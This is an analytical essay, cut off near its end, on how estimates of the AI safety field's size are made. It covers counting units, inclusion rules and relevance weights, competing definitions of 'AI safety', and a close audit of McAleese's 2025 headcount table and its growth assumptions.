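# What Counts as AI Safety Work When Sizing the Field

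## What an estimate of the field counts

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Some people use the term in a broad sense, for work against any harm from AI, including discrimination, privacy loss and unreliable products. Others use it in a narrow sense, only for work aimed at preventing catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI. The field has no register of members and no single journal, so anyone sizing it has to make an estimate, and the published estimates differ greatly.

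McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers. In *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 through 2023, or 7,500 a year. To write them all without outside co-authors, McAleese's 1,100 workers would each have needed to produce almost seven a year, and McAleese put the field at just 400 people in 2022. Most of the articles must therefore come from authors McAleese did not count. Both figures could still be right, because they measure different things under the name "AI safety."

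Every estimate of this kind goes through the same steps, whether or not its author writes them down. The estimator picks a unit, such as people or papers, and finds a sampling frame, meaning the list or database from which to draw them. An inclusion rule then settles which items on the list belong to the field. For each item that passes, the estimator decides how much of it is safety work and how much that work should count for, and then adds up:

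T = Σ n × f × w

The estimate is the sum of n × f × w over the included items, where n is the number of staff, papers or dollars, f is the share spent on included work, and w is a relevance weight from 0 to 1 for how much a unit of that work is worth relative to a unit of dedicated safety work. If a company has 40 engineers who spend a quarter of their time on included work, and the estimator thinks an hour of it is worth half an hour of dedicated safety research, the company adds 40 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5 to the total. Most published counts leave out w, which amounts to setting it to 1 for all included work and 0 for everything else.

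### Units and sampling frames

The simplest unit is a person. Many estimators prefer the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one FTE. Others count papers or dollars. These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. For example, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a study of how often safety and ethics researchers work together, used a filtered set of 6,442 conference papers on one subject or the other. Those papers had 20,690 authors, of whom only 4,564 had written more than one of them. Any of these three numbers could fairly be used as the size of this body of research, but none gives FTEs, because author lists don't record hours. A total in dollars can count a grant twice if the grant passes through an intermediary fund.

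An estimate can count only the people its sampling frame covers. McAleese worked from lists of organizations, so the total excluded any professor or engineer outside the listed groups. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, relied partly on a public database called AI Watch for *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people...* (2023). It warned that the estimate would be too low if the database lacked some organizations, and too high if the database listed people twice or still included people who had left.

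Estimates that count papers draw them from a set of journals or conferences. Roytburg and Miller took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, workshops included, and left out preprints. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, took 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences. ETO used a far larger collection of scholarly articles but included only those with English titles and abstracts, so it misses research published only in Chinese. Much safety research in the narrow sense is published as blog posts and company reports, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

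### The inclusion rule

ETO counts research that focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This definition, which ETO calls "broad by design", includes explainability, bias and resistance to corrupted data, as well as the alignment of AI systems with human intentions. 80,000 Hours used a much narrower definition, counting only time that seemed to go directly to reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It excluded people still training for such work and machine learning engineers whose systems might help safety research but had some other main purpose.

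A wider rule can exclude work that a narrower one would include. ETO's broad rule ordinarily leaves out research agendas and makes it hard for public-policy papers to qualify, while 80,000 Hours counted strategy and governance researchers.

Silva and Oduro came close to directly testing how much the rule for what counts as safety matters on its own. They took 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had already labeled as safety and applied a narrower rule, under which safety means research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Only 27% of the papers met this rule. Another 31% were classed as work on the reliability of ordinary systems, 10% as ethics, and 32% as general machine learning.

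Both teams had language models sort the papers, so sorting errors could explain some of this gap. But the two methods agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as ethics, which suggests that error is not the main cause. The disagreement over reliability papers seems to reflect a real difference in definition, since Roytburg and Miller's rule included robustness and verification work. The general machine learning papers are less clear. Silva and Oduro say these use safety vocabulary in another sense, and if so, many readers on either side of the dispute might agree to drop them.

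### The share of time and the relevance weight

An item that passes the rule may still be only partly safety work. McAleese counted teams that work full-time on safety and acknowledged that this could miss large numbers of staff who do some safety work. If 100 engineers at a laboratory each spend one day in five on safety, they do 20 FTEs of safety work, but a count of full-time teams would include none of it.

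Researchers who count papers have to make the same choice, usually with a threshold. Silva and Oduro identified 3,172 possible safety papers and kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least a co-equal goal, so a single decision about f removed almost a third. A paper with two equal goals still counted as one whole paper, although it would count as half under a strict reading of the formula. The label for whether safety was at least a co-equal goal was also the least reliable in the study. A second language model gave the same label as the first on 85% of papers, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

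Estimates that state a relevance weight are rare. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, set out to learn how much university researchers in neighboring areas contribute to the problem of controlling very advanced AI. Leech began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the relevant share of their work:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

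Here C is the share of AI work that goes to capabilities research (making systems able to do more or do it better), and S is the share that goes to the safety of present-day systems. CS is the share of capabilities research that also serves present-day safety, and SL is the share of present-day safety work that carries over to the long-term problem. With invented values of C = 0.9, S = 0.05 and 0.1 for each overlap, SR is 0.014, so a field of 90,000 yields 1,260 researchers' worth of relevant work. Leech assumed that this adjacent work is 80% less effective per unit than dedicated work, which makes w = 0.2 and reduces the 1,260 to 252.

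Leech meant the 80% as a harsh discount, chosen for the sake of argument, but commenters thought it too mild. One guessed that the dedicated safety community does about 70% of the work by value. The weight this implies for each adjacent researcher, w, depends on how many there are. With D dedicated researchers and A adjacent ones, D / (D + wA) = 0.7, so w = (3/7) × (D/A). If there are ten adjacent researchers for every dedicated one, w is about 0.04, roughly a fifth of the 0.2 implied by Leech's discount.

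Leech and the commenter disagree about whether people working on other problems end up helping with this one. Leech expected at least some work on current systems to transfer, while the commenter thought alignment probably needs focused attention. Leech also granted that the weight would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety turned out to be separate problems. Nobody has a measurement that would settle this. An estimator who uses both overlap shares and a weight must also avoid discounting twice for the same doubt. Still, readers can more easily replace the weight with another number if the estimator states it.

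### One company, several totals

Imagine an AI company with 200 people in jobs that someone might call safety work. It employs 20 alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), 40 engineers who train models on human feedback, 30 security staff, 10 fairness researchers and 100 content moderators. Everyone works full-time and every weight is 1.

| Who passes the inclusion rule | Total |
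|---|---|
| Alignment researchers only | 20 |
| Also engineers training models on human feedback | 60 |
| Also security staff | 90 |
| Also fairness researchers | 100 |
| Also content moderators | 200 |

The total grows tenfold although nobody is hired or changes jobs. The moderators account for half of the largest figure, so the decision whether to count them changes the total more than all the other decisions combined. Two estimators can also reach the same total by coincidence while counting different people. One who adds only the feedback engineers gets 60, and so does one who leaves them out but adds the security staff and the fairness researchers. An estimator who includes everyone but gives all except the alignment researchers Leech's weight of 0.2 gets 20 + 0.2 × 180 = 56.

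Each of these groups, along with a few that the company lacks, is a standing subject of dispute:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward outputs that people prefer, which can curb harmful behavior and also makes a better product.
- Work on adversarial robustness and security keeps a system behaving as intended when someone sets out to break it, and a bank may want that as much as anyone worried about extinction.
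- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, though a test does not by itself make the model safer.
- Fairness researchers and responsible AI programs deal with discrimination, privacy and accountability, mostly in systems already in use.
- Content moderators and the rest of a trust and safety department enforce an online service's rules on what its users may post and do.
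- Governance researchers, advocates, recruiters and operations staff may never touch a model, but the people who do often depend on them.

There is also relabeling, in which work starts or stops going by the name of safety while the work itself stays the same.

### Who uses the totals

Funders use comparisons with other fields to argue that a field needs money. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving (2025), a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, estimated that philanthropists gave about twenty times as much to climate risk mitigation in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. It put the climate figure at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. Both figures are at least in dollars. A reader of McAleese's post made a looser comparison, between the AI safety count and employment related to climate change.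 Another reader objected that the government's definition of "green jobs" does not describe research jobs. The gap between the two fields may well be large, but comparing a count of researchers with a count of a whole industry's workers can't show how large.

Career advisers want to know where one more person would matter most, and 80,000 Hours used its estimate of about 400 people to argue that the problem is highly neglected. Its earlier figure was 300. The author attributed the increase to a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers, so plotting the two figures as growth of a third would be misleading.

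Journalists tend to want one vivid number. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That estimate suits a narrow count of staff but would be far too low for everyone who wrote the articles ETO counts. When ETO's total stood at 30,000 papers, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research on the topic* (2024) presented that total as small in its headline, but acknowledged further down that 30,000 sounds significant for so young a technology.

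Governments see these figures in international rankings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses a country's research capacity partly by whether domestic institutions have published AI safety research since 2024. Under a broad definition, almost any country with an active computer science department would meet this criterion. ETO's *AI safety* page counts 11,829 articles for the United States and 6,772 for China from 2019 through 2024. An official who took the difference as the gap in national effort would overlook everything published only in Chinese.

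Ratios are even more sensitive than totals, because work removed from one count is often added to the other. Suppose the invented company also has 300 engineers who make its models more capable. It has 17 capabilities workers for every safety worker if the 40 feedback engineers count as capabilities staff, and 5 if they count as safety staff.

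## Competing definitions of AI safety

An inclusion rule requires a definition of AI safety, and at least four definitions are in use. They cover much of the same work but differ on whether the field includes theory, policy, and work on deliberate misuse of AI or discrimination by ordinary software.

The broadest definition covers preventing any harm from AI. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, describes safety as "the absence of harm to people or the environment" resulting from what a system does.

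A narrower definition covers only harm that nobody intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which shaped the field's early technical agenda, described its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Roytburg and Miller recount that its five problems included reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing what its designers wanted) and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Read literally, this definition excludes cases where a chatbot gives a criminal exactly what they asked for. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly limits safety to unintended harm in settings where nobody is attacking the system.

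In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Some people who use the term this way prefer "AI existential safety", which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction.

Safety engineers had their own definition of safety long before the present dispute. Under the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains, a system is safe if it poses no intolerable risk, and the size of a risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A system can therefore be safe even if it occasionally hurts someone. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, add that engineers have traditionally focused on harms to human health, property and the environment. They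 argue that the word has since spread to milder harms, such as a chatbot's effect on its user's mood, and to new kinds of harm, including both systemic injustice and human extinction. So neither side in the present dispute can claim the original meaning, since biased algorithms and rogue superintelligence were both later additions.

Here is how the four definitions sort some familiar kinds of work, if one takes them literally:

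| Work | Any harm | Unintended harm | Catastrophe | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing racial bias in hiring software | Yes | Yes, if nobody intended the bias | No | Traditionally no |
| Keeping self-driving cars from crashing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeping terrorists from getting weapons advice from a chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | Usually a security matter |
| Theorizing about whether advanced AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because of its methods |

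### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for the broad definition

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the most developed defense of the broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?* Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on bias, privacy or misinformation therefore counts on the same terms as research on extinction.

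The Safety Conception excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, work that seeks justice for people a system has already harmed, and work that values transparency for its own sake, unless the work also aims to reduce harm. An estimator who adopted this definition therefore couldn't count everyone who attends a fairness conference.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a community's manifest concept, which its members think they are using, from its operative concept, which actually determines how they apply the word. They argue that the manifest concept in AI safety is close to the Safety Conception, and cite Amodei's paper, the US AI Safety Institute, Wikipedia and a Georgetown University research center, all of which describe the field broadly in terms of harm, risk or unintended behavior.

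The two philosophers use the term "Catastrophic Conception" for a narrower definition that they say people often apply in practice. The same Wikipedia article also says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. A 2021 agenda for machine learning safety emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". In an overview of the field, the researcher Sam Bowman used "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The two philosophers also describe an Engineering Conception, under which work counts as AI safety only if it uses the methods of safety engineering.

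This evidence is suggestive, but they selected the passages and did not survey researchers. Several of the passages also state the narrow concept openly. One paper they quote describes "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to the survival of the human species, so it is not an example of researchers professing one concept and applying another. Some of the divergence may come from two groups using the same name for different things.

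In at least one case that fits their account well, the public description was deliberately broader than the motive. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, later explained in a post with a co-author that they had written it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The later post presented many of the same research areas in terms of existential risk.

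Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety people ought to use. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's central research programs belong together and whether it helps reduce harm from AI.

They illustrate their concept's explanatory power with two topics that seem to have little in common: philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and technical work on detecting unusual inputs. Both aim to prevent harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains less because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models, for example, produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training text. Many of the feared catastrophes are also larger versions of harms that other researchers already study,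 such as damage to democratic processes. The Engineering Conception would exclude the work on power-seeking, and a concept broader than their own would include projects with no common aim.

The practical argument involves three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm from AI they are expected to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third communities will pass over some useful projects and leave some knowledgeable people out of policy discussions.

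They add that the Catastrophic Conception excludes research on today's models unless its lessons will carry over to future systems. Two papers could report similar experiments, but only one might make that claim, probably because its authors already accepted the narrow concept. The concept also creates a risk for regulation, because a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on what it sells now.

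One objection to a broad field is that catastrophe would get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would only lose its automatic priority. A community that ranks work by merit would still put catastrophe first if work on it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it doesn't. Their recommendations include shared conferences, funders who don't require applicants to mention catastrophe, and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI laboratories.

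### The case for the narrow definition

People who favor the narrow definition tend to see the broad one as something their own community introduced and came to regret. In *Alignment and safety part one*, David Krueger recalls that the term "AI safety" was adopted around 2015, in what Krueger sees as an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by including problems like self-driving car crashes. The effort partly worked. But when Krueger became a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, the other research director identified as an AI safety researcher, not an "existential safety" researcher. Krueger says people had popularized the term "existential safety" precisely to fight this dilution.

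They also argue that catastrophe from advanced AI is a different problem. *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), a former colleague's summary of the views of an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "AI existential safety", describes Critch as treating existential safety as part of AI safety but as "an extreme special case with unique challenges". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies one such challenge. Engineers usually improve safety by studying failures, but nobody can learn from a failure that humanity does not survive or never recovers from.

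Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related distinction among causes of severe harm. Standard safety engineering can address ordinary mistakes, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Misuse and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) are harder to address because the user or the AI system is working against the safeguards. The paper therefore concentrates on those two and sets aside structural risks, which are harms that arise among many people, organizations or AI systems and could not have been prevented by fixing any one of them. Each structural risk may need its own approach. DeepMind doesn't claim that everything outside the paper's scope falls outside AI safety, but the paper illustrates how a narrower subject lets researchers propose a single strategy.

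Advocates of the narrow sense also argue that a broad label hides how few people work on preventing catastrophe. Companies have commercial reasons to make a chatbot polite or a car reliable, but Critch argued in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast that industry incentives do not naturally cover existential safety. If he is right, a total that includes reliability work could grow for years even if work on existential safety did not.

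Silva and Oduro's count seems to support this, although they don't use it to argue that catastrophe is neglected. Even under their narrow definition, only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling uncooperative AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. That share probably understates work on catastrophe. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the papers, and many people do that work because they fear catastrophe.

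A final argument is that ranking research areas requires a fairly specific goal. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) assessed existing areas by how much contributing to them might help reduce existential risk. The goal "reduce harm" gives much less guidance because it doesn't specify how to compare a small chance of extinction with discrimination that is certainly happening.

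A broad definition can also cause political problems. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) reported that someone who attended a White House advisory committee meeting worried that a broad definition lumps inherently political subjects like content moderation together with the risk of bioweapons. Krueger thinks something like this has since happened, with opponents associating AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction.

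### Which concept serves research better

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the stronger explanatory argument, at least for technical work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines AI safety from a safety engineering standpoint, raises a problem for any definition with a severity threshold. One such definition requires "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". If developers give a system a badly specified goal, it would be odd if this became a hazard only once the damage passed the threshold, since the fault is there from the start and nobody knows in advance how much harm it will do.

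Proponents of a narrow definition are still right about part of the field. Work on today's harms offers only limited practice in supervising a system that understands its work better than its supervisors do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves write that harms from autonomous, agentic AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. This supports treating some catastrophic risks as a specialty with its own methods, but it doesn't justify reserving the term "AI safety" for that specialty.

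Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument is weaker. The broad community in their comparison ranks projects by expected harm reduction. A community that did this well would outperform almost any rival, so the comparison assumes good judgment, while real funders misjudge projects. They point out that work on existing systems is much easier to assess, but this weakens their argument, because funders using a broad definition might favor whatever shows measurable results, even if less measurable work on catastrophe would prevent more harm. In replying to the worry about priorities, they assume that people can recognize merit. They also don't weigh the kind of political drawbacks that Krueger describes.

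A broad field can still set priorities. Medicine includes both acne and pandemics, and medical funders still rank projects. Critch's own ranking covered areas that many people would not call existential safety. A ranking needs a stated goal, which a field of any breadth can have. The main disagreement seems to be over how likely and how bad an AI catastrophe would be compared with present harms, and no definition can settle that.

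### The scope of "safety" in official documents

Governments have recently been narrowing the term. The best evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The report focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition also addressed, to other assessments.

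The remaining scope is still much wider than extinction. The risk chapters cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy. Effects on jobs can even fall outside the report's own glossary, which defines a safe AI system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", because a system can put people out of work while working as intended and without being misused.

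Bengio and colleagues say that their narrower scope complements a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report* appeared in July 2026. The seven domains in the *Preliminary Report* include the economy, the environment, human rights and child safety. It covers much of what the safety report dropped, but its title doesn't include the word "safety", and its subtitle refers to "opportunities, risks and impacts".

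The British government moved in the same direction. Fearnley and Habli cite its discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which listed bias and labor disruption among the harms relevant to safety, and a 2024 document from its AI Safety Institute that included systemic discrimination. In 2025 the government renamed the institute and refocused it on security and crime.

Companies' definitions are mostly narrower still. Silva and Oduro report that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions they found are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. *The Conscience Fallacy* questions whether "safety" is the right word for such frameworks, since they mainly enforce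 limits the developers set themselves. In engineering terms, that is security, and it doesn't establish that society would tolerate the remaining risk.

### Structural harm

Some critics think the official meaning was too narrow from the beginning. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, gives the example of an applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with race or gender. This can happen without a bug or a hack. If the system doesn't explain its decisions, the applicant may never find out, and so can't complain. P. calls this structural harm, and argues that a notion of safety aimed at visible failures will miss it unless developers also have to be transparent about code and data, the objectives they have built in, and individual decisions.

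P. fears that the label could itself cause harm. Companies could apply the term "safe AI" to predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing or software that holds down gig workers' wages, because these systems do what their owners designed them to do. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* records calls to extend the discussion of harm beyond bias and harmful outputs to warfare, policing and the algorithms that decide who qualifies for benefits.

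P., writing about the summits and announcements of late 2023, conceded that some of those documents mentioned unaccountable power and human rights, but complained that the practical proposals did little about either. The British documents show that not all official definitions were narrow at the time, but changes since then have made the criticism more apt.

Silva and Oduro go further and argue that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought lets one kind of person stand for all of humanity. Racial harm is nearly absent from the safety papers they studied, but their data can't show why. Someone who holds the narrow view could answer that extinction would kill people of every race. That would justify giving extinction priority, but not excluding all lesser harms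 from "safety".

### What a count needs from a definition

None of this settles which definition an estimator should use, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose their concept to explain a field and reduce harm, while a count is meant to answer a specific question about numbers. A reader could accept the Safety Conception completely and still want to know how many people are trying to prevent extinction, which a broad total wouldn't show. Similarly, a narrow total wouldn't show a government how many people are working against the harms its citizens already face.

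The choice of definition matters even more for estimates of growth. Suppose 10,000 people work to prevent harm from AI, and 500 of them work to prevent catastrophe. If another 500 join the work on catastrophe, the narrow count doubles and the broad one rises by 5%. If 5,000 people take up fairness research instead, the broad count rises by half and the narrow one stays the same. A broad label can therefore hide a small group, but estimators can fix this by publishing subtotals. Fearnley and Habli see a similar benefit in broad definitions generally, because such definitions lead people to specify which harms they mean.

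An official definition is a poor basis for measuring the field's growth if it keeps changing. Someone using the International AI Safety Report to size the field would have counted privacy researchers under the 2025 edition but might have dropped them under the 2026 edition, even though the researchers were doing the same work.

To produce subtotals, estimators must also be able to tell the groups apart. Those who count staff often rely on team and organization names, so if AI laboratories merged their ethics and safety teams, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini advise, the number of people working on catastrophic risk would be harder to determine.

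## Counting staff at safety organizations and AI companies

Most attempts to count the people in AI safety start from organizations, because these have names and staff pages and nobody keeps records of how individual researchers divide their time. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is a useful example because it gives a figure for every technical organization on its list, so anyone can redo the sum.

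McAleese first collected the names of organizations, using Google searches, the AI research tool Gemini Deep Research, and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers. McAleese then visited each organization's website and guessed its number of FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and the work it had produced. When a commenter asked about the method, McAleese called the final figure for each organization "an intuitive guess". For policy organizations, McAleese also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. At AI companies, McAleese looked for whole teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

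The guesses for technical organizations still operating in 2025 add up to 604 FTEs. McAleese put non-technical work at 500, which makes about 1,100 in all. The 2022 version of the estimate had 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Here are some of the technical rows:

| Organization | Founding year used | Category | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Evaluations | 50 |
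| Anthropic | 2021 | Interpretability | 40 |
| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | 2023 | Evaluations | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Miscellaneous | 30 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | Language model safety | 15 |

Unlike these five, more than half of the 69 rows list five FTEs or fewer, and some list only one person. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 85 FTEs, or 14% of the technical total, and each has fewer than the British government's institute.

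The figures also vary in quality. Thirty-three of the 69 are multiples of five, which suggests that many were rounded. METR's 31 looks like a count of names on a staff page, while the figures for the large companies look more like guesses. McAleese gave each organization only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic appear under interpretability, whatever they work on. The subtotals for each kind of research are therefore less reliable than the overall total.

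### Why the post has two technical totals

The text of the post gives 629 technical FTEs, including 25 at organizations that have closed. The rows of the table also add up to 629, but its bottom row shows 645.

The larger number is left over from an earlier version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. After a commenter noticed, McAleese replaced the two rows with one row of 30 and changed the text, but not the table's total. That total was already slightly off, because the rows had added up to 649. The non-technical figures don't match either. The text gives 500 FTEs, while the table gives 489 and lists four fewer organizations.

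Errors of this size barely affect a total of 1,100, but the correction shows how uncertain the figures for individual organizations are. The estimate for Apart Research fell from 50 FTEs to 30 without anyone leaving, and that drop of 20 is larger than McAleese's figure for all technical safety staff at OpenAI.

### Filling in earlier years

McAleese estimated each organization's staff only for 2025. To draw a graph going back to 2010, McAleese assumed that every organization had always been its current size. The graph therefore includes 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind from 2010 onward, more than half of its total of roughly 50 for 2015. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

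The 2022 version instead assumed that an organization starts with one FTE and grows by the same number each year until it reaches its current size. That would give DeepMind about 11 safety FTEs in 2015 rather than 30. McAleese pointed out that this assumption also has a weakness, because some organizations grow quickly and then level off.

Under the new assumption, the total on this graph can rise only when a new organization appears, so the 21% annual growth in technical FTEs that McAleese reports leaves out all hiring by existing safety organizations. If Anthropic had 10 safety researchers in 2021 and hired the other 30 later, the graph would show all 40 in 2021 and no growth afterward. One commenter compared the 21% with a guess of 30–40% a year for capabilities research and inferred that safety was falling behind. That may be true, but a rate that omits this hiring can't support the comparison.

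The growth since 2022 is uncertain for the same reason. McAleese's two published figures show technical staff doubling from 300 to about 600. But the organizations in the 2025 table that existed by 2022 total 386 FTEs, and using that as the 2022 figure gives growth of only 56%. The 300 is probably too low because it came from a shorter list, and the 386 is probably too high because it includes people hired after 2022. If the guesses made in 2022 were sound and few organizations have shrunk since, growth was between 56% and 100%.

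Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. The figure for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. The commenter suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the current count is probably missing many people too. The commenter estimated that the true number is 50–100% higher, which would bring the technical total to between 900 and 1,200.

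McAleese attributed the higher figures to a longer list of organizations and the new assumption about past years. For 2016, at least, the new assumption is enough to explain the increase. Applying the old assumption to the new list gives about 34 FTEs for that year, which is consistent with the old figure of fewer than 50. So the revision is poor evidence that the 2025 count misses people. The forecast in the 2022 version is slightly better evidence. It predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and McAleese later counted 604. Some of that difference could come from organizations missing from the old list, though some could come from faster growth than McAleese expected.

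### Staff outside the listed teams

The people the method leaves out are better evidence of an undercount. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that the post really measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". McAleese agreed and said this number was a proxy for the size of the field.

The undercount matters most at large companies, because safety work there can be spread across many teams that have other names. Imagine a company with a full-time safety team of 15, plus 200 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. An estimator could truthfully report any of three numbers:

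- 15, counting only the full-time team
- 35 FTEs, adding the engineers' time
- 215 people, counting everyone who does some safety work

The figure of 35 is the best measure of effort but the hardest to obtain, because it depends on how much of their time the engineers spend on safety, which an outsider can't see and the company may not record. The total would be 25 if they spent a twentieth of their time on it, and 55 if they spent a fifth. Many of the engineers might also disagree about which of their tasks are safety work. Someone who makes a model follow instructions more reliably could reasonably count that as safety work or not.

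Counting everyone at safety organizations can also overcount, since some of their staff do other work. A researcher at one university center on McAleese's non-technical list thought only about a quarter of the center's 25 FTEs should be counted. The commenter from academia also mentioned overcounting, but expected the undercount to be larger.

McAleese tried to get around the lack of company data by using research agendas and publications to estimate how many people had produced them. This probably works better for a small research group than for a company that keeps much of its work private. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* illustrates the difficulty. Finke had a language model judge from the titles whether 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind were about safety. The safety share had been falling at Anthropic and rising at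 OpenAI.

Commenters doubted that the safety share of a company's publications revealed much about its effort on safety. Anthropic publishes some of its safety research on a separate site that Finke hadn't included. The companies also rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety can be a larger share of their publications than of their work. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with language models, which lowers its safety share. The main problem, which Finke acknowledged, is that the analysis treats every publication as equal.

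The same problem affects estimates of staff. OpenAI's 59 posts cover about ten years and Anthropic's 86 cover about five, but Finke thought OpenAI had a higher bar for posting. If so, estimating staff from the number of posts would give too low a figure for OpenAI. McAleese's figure for DeepMind was 30 FTEs, but a commenter thought its safety team already had more than 40 people.

Job advertisements are another public source, but they don't show how many staff work on safety. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. It does not report how much of that research was on safety. It also warns that openings are a poor guide to current staff, since a team with 20 openings may not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or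 none.

### Olson's count and the figures for OpenAI

Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column covers only AI companies. It gives a "rough estimate" of their staffing and contrasts investment in "safety-oriented roles" with spending on making AI more powerful.

Olson's count is available only second-hand and should be treated as unconfirmed. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news-curation site, reports that Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat also gives figures of about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but does not make clear whether Olson produced them.

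If the figure of 200 is right, it is about 13 times McAleese's count of 15 for the same company. The counts could differ because of their dates, rules or data.

McAleese's count is from September 2025, six months before the column, but that explains very little of the gap between them. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, a team of 15 would have grown to 16 or 17 by the time of the column. OpenAI may have hired faster, but its safety staff would have had to grow about thirteenfold in those six months to reach 200.

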